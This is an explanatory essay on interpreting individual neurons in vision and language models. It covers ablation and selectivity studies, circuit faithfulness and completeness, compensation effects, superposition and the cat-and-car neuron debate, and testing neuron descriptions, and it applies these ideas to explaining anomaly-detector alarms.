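It is tempting to think that a neuron that responds only to cats must be important for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. If a neuron averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

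The study tested three networks that classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the two convolutional networks, a whole filter counted as one neuron. The researchers set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. A neuron's selectivity hardly predicted how much harm its removal did. The correlation was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing a more selective neuron tended to do less harm, although almost all of this effect came from the early layers. Selective neurons were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. The researchers warned that studying a network through its most selective neurons could be misleading.

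They also found that networks that perform well on new images depend less on individual neurons. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more neurons from each. The five that generalised best withstood the removals better than the five that generalised worst.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Their classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and ski resorts, and its last convolutional layer had 512 filters. For each kind of scene, they removed one filter at a time and ranked the filters by how much their removal impaired the network's recognition of that scene in the training images. Then they removed the top-ranked filters together and tested the network on other images.

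The network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from everything else was measured on a balanced scale, where guessing gives 50%. Guessing among all 365 classes gives 0.27%.

| Filters removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

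Without 20 of its 512 filters, the network could barely recognise a ski resort, but it classified scenes in general almost as well as before. It could still recognise ski resorts using only those 20 filters, but almost nothing else. The four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important filters reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

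### How both results can be true

Morcos and colleagues measured the error over all classes, while Bau and colleagues measured the harm to one class at a time. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared the two measures in another scene classifier. Removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

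Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a filter's selectivity was a poor guide to the overall harm from removing it, but a good guide to the largest harm to any single class. Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates a filter's typical effect. Some of those losses could be chance, but chance can't explain them all, because the damaged classes matched what the filters responded to. Removing the five most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random filters made almost no difference.

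Selectivity for a class is different from selectivity for an object. A filter that detects snow might respond to ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths. Its class selectivity would be modest because it responds to several classes, but the network could still need it to recognise each of them. Morcos and colleagues noted that they hadn't tested selectivity for features such as snow.

Similarly, removing one channel from a defect detector might make it miss most chipped rims while barely changing its average AUROC.

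### Training a network without selective neurons

Removing a neuron shows only how a finished network depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective neurons in the first place. They added a term to the training goal, so that the network minimised

classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective neurons and a positive α encourages them. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was as accurate as an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy much more, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet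 at the strongest setting reported.

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had also become less selective, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity. But an ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has learned, so removing them could harm its performance. Selective neurons may also help a network to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters in the first passes through the training data, a period that Leavitt and Morcos had mostly not examined separately.

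### A circuit for choosing the right verb

With language models, researchers can be more ambitious and try to find all the neurons behind one behaviour. A circuit is a small set of units and connections within a network that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for a circuit behind Llama 3.1 8B's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

Their sentences followed four templates. The simplest gave only a subject, such as "The parents". The others added words around the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the noun nearest the verb can differ in number from the subject. For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the model's raw score for the incorrect verb from its raw score for the correct one. The result, m, is positive when the model prefers the correct verb.

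To choose the neurons, they compared each sentence with a partner whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". A neuron's importance was the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how sensitive m is to that neuron. For example, if a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3, and each extra unit adds 0.2 to m, its importance is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. They averaged this over 300 pairs per template, kept the neurons with the highest averages, and tested them on 40 other pairs.

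Fixing a neuron at its average activation, known as mean ablation, removes its information about the current sentence but still gives the later layers a signal of ordinary size. The researchers measured m in four conditions: with the whole model M intact, with only the circuit C intact, with everything except the circuit intact (written M∖C), and with every candidate neuron ablated (written ∅). They combined the averages into two numbers:

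faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated one scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If the model scores 0.4 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. A value of 0 means that none of the preference remains without the circuit, so the circuit includes everything the preference depends on.

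Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs alone, and completeness measures how well the model performs without it. If the model still scored 3.2 without the circuit, completeness would be 0.8 and faithfulness would still be 0.9. Either the circuit or the rest of the model would then be enough to choose the verb.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the about 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to a perfect score on both measures. They estimated each neuron's importance with RelP, which, like NERO, is based on layer-wise relevance propagation. The comparison that found neuron circuits to be about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs used integrated gradients, an older estimate that needed more neurons than RelP for the same result.

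The 200 neurons don't choose the verb on their own. The researchers ablated only the neurons, so the attention blocks, which carry information about the subject to the position just before the verb, kept working. A list of neurons also doesn't show how they work together. When the researchers traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

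### From Dallas to Austin

Choosing a verb takes little reasoning. Arora and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin without writing down the middle step.

For the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the model's most likely answers. Each neuron already had a short description written by a language model. The researchers chose 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

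Suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases, each time in a way that fitted the group's label. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing the group for the general idea of a state had no such effect.

They also scaled one neuron from the "say a capital" group across all 50 questions in their collection. This alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

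These experiments show much more than those on H-Neurons, which gave little control over factual errors. The researchers named a group of neurons, predicted what it would do on a particular question, and confirmed the prediction by changing those neurons. This is good evidence that neurons can explain an individual output. But the explanation for Dallas covers only 23 neurons, chosen partly because their descriptions made sense, and leaves out the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

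### Does a circuit hold for every example?

The tasks are also narrow. The verb test uses four templates and requires a choice between two words. Anomalies seldom follow a template, so an explanation of them has to work on varied inputs.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how stable circuits are in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest estimated importance. They listed the neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets. With their main method, the list typically covered 3.9% of the neurons in an example's own set. When they used whole attention heads and MLPs instead of neurons, the figure was 88.6%.

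Removing the neurons on a task's shared list lowered accuracy on that task by an average of 29.4 points more than removing those on another task's list, so the neurons were fairly specific to the task. But most of the neurons that seemed important for one example were missing from the task's shared list. Part of this mismatch may be noise, because the top 10% includes more than 20,000 neurons, many of which probably have tiny effects. But smaller sets also overlapped much less at the level of neurons than at the level of heads and MLPs.

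Changing the form of a task can also change the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that only 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions. The circuit for verb agreement may be unusually stable. According to a review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that another model, Gemma 2B, used a highly consistent circuit for verb agreement in English and Spanish. A result about verb agreement may therefore overstate how stable neuron circuits are on other tasks.

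### When other parts compensate

Removing an important part of a network may do little harm if another part takes over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different statement, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the original answer.

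When an attention layer was removed, a later one sometimes contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the raw score for "baseball". If it is removed, a later attention layer adds 1.4 more than usual and the late MLPs subtract 0.7 less. The score then falls by only 0.9, so a researcher looking only at the final score would underestimate the removed layer's contribution by 70%. The model recovered about that share of the loss in its middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

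Engineers sometimes train networks with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network learns to work without them. This model's training didn't use dropout, so dropout can't be the cause here.

Removing parts of a network one at a time can even make a whole group of important parts look unimportant. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They found three connections between components that seemed central to the task. Accuracy stayed at or above 99.8% when any one of them was removed, but fell below 32% when any two were.

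The rest of a network can compensate for a removed unit, so a small effect is weak evidence that the unit is unimportant. A large effect is stronger evidence that it matters, since compensation would normally have made the effect smaller. McGrath and colleagues point out that removal remains informative because compensation is usually only partial. Researchers can also remove a whole group at once, as the completeness test does. When Arora and colleagues removed about 200 neurons, the model's preference for the correct verb almost disappeared, so the remaining neurons evidently couldn't make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so their results don't show how often single neurons compensate for one another.

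Compensation also affects how an engineer should measure a neuron's role in an alarm. An engineer who wants to know where the score came from should measure the neuron's direct contribution with everything else held fixed, but testing whether removing the neuron would stop the alarm requires letting the rest of the network respond.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Ablating a neuron may also harm the network's performance even if the neuron carried no useful information. For example, if a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives the later layers a signal they have never received, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

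Replacing a neuron's output with its average isn't always safer than setting it to zero. A neuron that outputs 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never outputs. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that setting filters to their averages did more damage. A likely reason is that their filters used ReLU, so zero was an ordinary output. For the huge, nearly constant activations in CLIP, the average was safer.

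McGrath and colleagues avoided both by using real activations from other statements. The results varied a lot with the statement they used, so they averaged over 15 of them. Real activations can still form a combination that wouldn't normally occur, such as one layer's output for baseball alongside the other layers' outputs for a question about France.

A control can show how much of the harm comes from the disturbance itself. Li and Subramani removed an equal number of random neurons and counted only the extra harm from removing the selected ones. They also repeated their experiments by setting neurons to average values instead of zero, and reached the same conclusions.

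The objection applies less to a high faithfulness score. Strange activations can easily stop a model from choosing the correct verb, but they are unlikely to make it choose correctly across 40 new pairs of sentences. Arora and colleagues fixed almost every neuron at its average and the model still preferred the correct verbs, so the remaining neurons must have been carrying useful information. The objection applies more to the steering results, because multiplying an activation by −4 can push it far outside its normal range.

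### Several circuits can fit equally well

More than one circuit may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the correct answer every time.

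The neurons in a single circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a network could calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, each of the 85 circuits allowed about 536 consistent assignments of logical operations to its neurons, more than 45,000 in all. Many of the circuits probably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But interpretations that assign different logical operations to the neurons do disagree about how the network works.

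The problem also arose outside XOR. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once allowed fewer explanations, so there might also be fewer in a model that has to use its neurons efficiently. The researchers accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

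Their test for a circuit resembles faithfulness, because it checks only whether the circuit works alone. Testing for completeness as well should narrow the choice of circuits. If two separate circuits can each perform the task, removing one should leave the other working, so neither would pass the completeness test.

Completeness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the only one. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could complete the sentences about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Each circuit was 100% accurate alone. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common. When the researchers removed either circuit, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names.

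This is puzzling, because removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 shared connections, or the thousands of other connections still present interfere with it. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal made the model fail, so it may have included some connections only because removing them helped cause that failure. Still, both circuits passed both tests. The connections ran between attention heads and MLPs, so the result may not apply directly to neurons. But when Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate which neurons mattered for the same task, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16.

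How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. An engineer trying to stop a false alarm can use any group of neurons that controls it. An inspector who wants to know why the alarm went off has more cause to worry if two engineers return with different lists of neurons. But both sets of neurons might respond to the same crack in the bottle, in which case the engineers would disagree about the network's wiring but give the inspector the same answer.

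### Applying the two formulas to an anomaly score

The same tests would work on a detector, although Li and colleagues didn't try removing LAKE's channels. An engineer would replace m with the anomaly score S of one flagged bottle and choose a group of channels C that supposedly explains the alarm. To remove a channel, the engineer could give it the value it has in the most similar patch of a good bottle, a value that at least occurs naturally.

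Suppose the alarm threshold is 5, the flagged bottle scores 10, and replacing all the channels lowers its score to 2. We can also compare two bottles with the same score but different faults.

| | Cracked bottle | Cracked and discoloured bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Full score, S(M) | 10 | 10 |
| All channels replaced, S(∅) | 2 | 2 |
| Only the group kept, S(C) | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Only the group replaced, S(M∖C) | 3.6 | 8 |
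| Faithfulness | 6.4 / 8 = 0.8 | 6.4 / 8 = 0.8 |
| Completeness | 1.6 / 8 = 0.2 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |

For both bottles, the group of neurons is enough to raise the alarm. Replacing the group stops the alarm for the cracked bottle, but for the other bottle the discolouration keeps the alarm on. An inspector told only about this group would repair the wrong part of the process, or only half of it. The engineer should therefore report the two ratios and whether each score crosses the threshold.

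If the score is a plain sum over channels, the second test gives no new information. Let dₖ be the amount by which replacing channel k lowers the score. Faithfulness is the sum of dₖ inside the group divided by the sum over all channels, and completeness is the sum outside the group divided by the same total. In that case the two always add up to 1, as they do for the cracked bottle. For the discoloured bottle they add up to 1.55, so the effects of the group and the other channels overlap. This can happen with a detector that scores a photograph by its worst patch, because either fault alone can produce a high maximum. A total below 1 would mean that the channels have their full effect only in combination.

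The engineer should choose the group before running the test, for instance the ten channels with the largest shares of the distance, and compare its result with those of random groups of ten. The engineer should also report the result for each alarm, because a high average can hide alarms that the group doesn't explain.

When the engineer replaces channels in the final feature vector, no later layers can compensate. Removing neurons deeper inside the network is riskier, because an anomaly detector is built to respond to unfamiliar activations, and ablation can create them. Removing a neuron unrelated to the crack might therefore raise the score. The engineer could check for this by making the same change while the network processes good bottles. If their scores rose from 1 to 4, the detector would be reacting to the ablation, and a similar rise on the cracked bottle would be weak evidence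 of why the detector flagged it.

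## The cat-and-car neuron and whether neurons can be named

An engineer who ablates neurons may find that an alarm depended on ten of them. The list helps an inspector only if someone can say what each neuron responds to. Researchers long doubted that anyone could do this for most neurons, partly because of neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. That neuron fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

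If 4e:55 caused an alarm about a bottle, the engineer would have nothing useful to report, since the photograph contains neither a cat nor a car. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions other neurons in vision models that fire for unrelated groups of images, such as "poetry" and "dice".

### Three features in two neurons

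The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to several features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout.

dipamp, in *the shape of thoughts*, gives a simple case. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles, but it can hold three if they are 120 degrees apart. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, whose outputs can be negative, the three features look like this:

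| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can recover the features by taking the dot product of the two activations with each feature's arrow and applying ReLU. When only A is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer detects both features at half strength. The network loses little as long as the features rarely occur together.

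Neither neuron has a single meaning here. Neuron 2, for example, is positive for B and negative for C. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with only two features could store them as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features. Anthropic (2023) likewise concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which approximate a list of activations h as

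h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that feature, with most of the strengths at zero. Given enough examples from the network above, a sparse autoencoder could learn the three arrows and rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as "B, at strength 1".

The results on real language models disappointed many researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that decomposed the same model obtained different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. The features also leave part of the vectors undescribed, and PatchCore detected anomalies almost as well from that remainder as from the full vectors.

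### From cats and cars to a V shape

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the neuron. It detects a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that other pointed shapes, such as a bullet train's nose or a pool table's corner, also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. A later revision of the essay explained that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is their common feature.

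"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers cases that the old one gives no reason to expect, such as the pool table. It also excludes a dobermann's face and a snail's shell, which the neuron does not respond to, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Some neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things turn out to respond to one when researchers look at the inputs more carefully. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a language-model neuron that fired mostly for "pr", but also for some Bengali and for web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. The Base64 strings decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

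Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

The essay also disputes the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. Superposition requires a later layer to recover the feature from the mixture, as in the example with three arrows. Cammarata found no later neuron that did this, and concluded that the dog neurons weren't storing a car feature.

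Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, however, were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If that is right, a network's design largely determines whether an engineer can name its neurons.

Older networks may be harder to interpret for this reason. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that explanations based on single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. This is the opposite of the argument for keeping LAKE's original channels instead of using PCA.

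### What the audits counted

Three figures from this dispute look as though they measure the same thing.

| Model and date | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short description captured over half of a neuron's variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A neuron had one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | A neuron pole had one main job | about 90% |

Cammarata describes the 2023 figure only as the share of neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The criterion in the table comes from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which reports that GPT-4 wrote descriptions capturing over half the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. That is 1.7%, so it is probably the same result.

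To calculate the share of variance, researchers use a description to predict the neuron's activation for each piece of text:

share captured = 1 − Σ(a − s)² / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is the real activation, s is the predicted activation and ā is the average real activation. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

A neuron that clearly responds most to one thing can still score badly on this measure. Cammarata mentions one that fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Suppose that in 100,000 passages its activation is 10 for ten passages about the Titanic, 2 for 2,000 passages about other voyages, and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that the description "the Titanic" leads to a prediction of 10 for the Titanic passages and 0 for all others. The squared errors add up to 2,000 × 2² = 8,000, while the total variation is about 8,830,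 so the description explains only 9% of the variance. The neuron would count as a failure by the 2023 standard, though it could count as a success by the 2026 one.

The third figure also uses a different unit. A neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two weighted sums, the gate and the up value. It passes the gate through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces very negative ones almost to zero. It then multiplies the result by the up value. With a gate of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. With an up value of −2, it is −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Its positive and negative activations can therefore have different meanings, so Cammarata's audit counts them separately, as two poles.

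Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes neurons look cleaner. In the example with three arrows, neither neuron has a single meaning. But neuron 1's positive pole means A, neuron 2's positive pole means B and its negative pole means C, so three of the four poles have a single meaning. In Qwen3-32B, if 90% of poles had a single meaning and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have a single meaning in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two meanings, one for each pole.

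The two GPT-2 XL figures are more comparable, because the model is the same and its neurons barely have a negative pole, since their activation function never goes below about −0.17. The newer figure comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain much of the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools may well explain some of it, but the criterion also changed. thezvi makes a similar point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%.

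Cammarata calls the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary and warns that its results depend on how many weak activations the researchers include and what they count as one thing. In the audit, an estimated 7% or so of poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

### Neel Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

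Knowing how the "do it yourself" neuron developed lets us understand why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself." But an operator who has to act on a single alarm still can't tell from the neuron firing which of the two was in the text.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial answer. Working with a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each of a neuron's activations and which later ones it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Similarity of connections is a firmer criterion than whether two topics seem related to a reader, though someone still has to decide how similar the connections must be. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely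 polysemantic.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything it does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it fires together with a representation of socks.

The companion paper's results leave open the possibility that weak activations nobody has described are unimportant for nearly all inputs but essential for a few unusual ones. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers on each input raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions on typical text depend mostly on the strong activations. But the 2.9% is an average. If the whole increase came from 1% of passages, and those passages had average error before the ablation, their error would rise by 290%.

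### Naming a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that fires for unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

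One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automated description of when this neuron fires, the kind earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John.

To read what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which builds on a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement, researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the last layer moves in response. Averaging over many texts gives a matrix J, the typical effect of that layer on the last one. For a neuron with output weights w, they can then calculate

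word scores = U × J × w

where U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every word. The words with the highest scores are those that a positive activation makes more likely. A negative activation adds the opposite of w, so it favours the words at the other end of the list. The "John" neuron works this way, since it has an open gate only when its activation is negative.

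Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable, much as Arora and colleagues found with the Texas and Austin neurons.

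These names are more useful for explaining a model's answer than for explaining an anomaly alarm. Knowing that a neuron promoted "John" helps an engineer understand why a language model gave an answer. But RangeAD counts a neuron whenever its activation is out of range, regardless of what the neuron promotes. If the "John" neuron contributed to an alarm, the operator would need to know whether the text was about passwords or the Gospels, and the name doesn't show which.

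In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors from neurons whose meanings they had looked up first. To find harmful text, they chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readings. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike LAKE's unnamed channels, each neuron has a stated reason for being in the detector. However, someone must describe the target in advance, which is possible for harmful text but not for a fault nobody has seen before.

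### Testing a description

A description of a neuron can fail by missing cases where the neuron fires or by covering cases where it doesn't. Suppose a neuron fires for 100 of 10,000 passages, and nearly all of those 100 are about Colorado. The table compares three descriptions of this neuron and the claim that it never fires. Precision is how often the neuron fires for passages that fit the description, and recall is how often the description fits passages for which the neuron fires.

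| Description | Passages that fit | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, all passages | Accuracy, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 100 | 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Denver | 40 | 100% | 40% | 99.4% | 70% |
| American states | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 91.0% | 95% |
| Never fires | 0 | – | 0% | 99.0% | 50% |

As with rare faults, accuracy over all the passages is almost useless here, since the label "never fires" gets 99%. The balanced test uses equal numbers of passages where the neuron fires and random passages where it doesn't. It shows that "Denver" is too narrow, but "American states" still gets 95%, even though the neuron stays inactive on nine out of ten passages that fit it. Few random passages mention any American state, so the test rarely reveals that this label is too broad, whereas passages about Utah would reveal it immediately.

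This matters for the companion paper, in which a language model used the descriptions to predict whether neurons would fire, with 95% accuracy against random text. That result is good evidence that the descriptions cover most of what activates the neurons, but weaker evidence that they are narrow enough.

Two of the paper's other tests add to this evidence. In one, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations that a language model had predicted word by word from the neuron's description. A score of 73% means that the predicted activations undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible substitute would. This test is more demanding than predicting whether a neuron fires, because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. It applied only where activations were strong. In the other test, the descriptions helped a model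 to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

Earlier descriptions did much worse. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fired for all and only the texts its description covered, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the described concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

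The measure also needs checking. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed two sanity checks that corrupt the list of cases where a concept is present. One removes many of the correct cases and the other adds many wrong ones. A good measure should fall sharply both times, but many common measures did not. In the table's first row, randomly deleting half of the 100 passages that fit "Colorado" would leave precision at about 95%, and adding 100 wrong ones would leave recall at 95%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would fall from 0.95 to about 0.63 in either case.

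### Does a name still apply to an anomaly?

Researchers usually write and test descriptions of neurons using ordinary inputs, but explaining an anomaly requires descriptions that hold for unusual ones. A description can fit 99% of a neuron's activations and still be wrong about the one that triggered the flag.

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If 99 of its 100 strongest activations on ordinary text come from Colorado, "Colorado" is an excellent description by any of the measures above. But the name would mislead the operator if a monitor trained on travel articles about Colorado flagged a report of a tornado in Kansas because of this neuron. The monitor has learned to treat Colorado as normal, so the activations it flags are more likely than usual to come from the rare mode.

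Descriptions of shapes may apply to new kinds of images better than lists of objects do. If 4e:55 fires unusually strongly for a bottle, "cats and cars" doesn't help the inspector, but "V shape" gives them something to look for in the photograph, such as a pointed chip in the rim. If there is no V, the description is either wrong for this image or incomplete.

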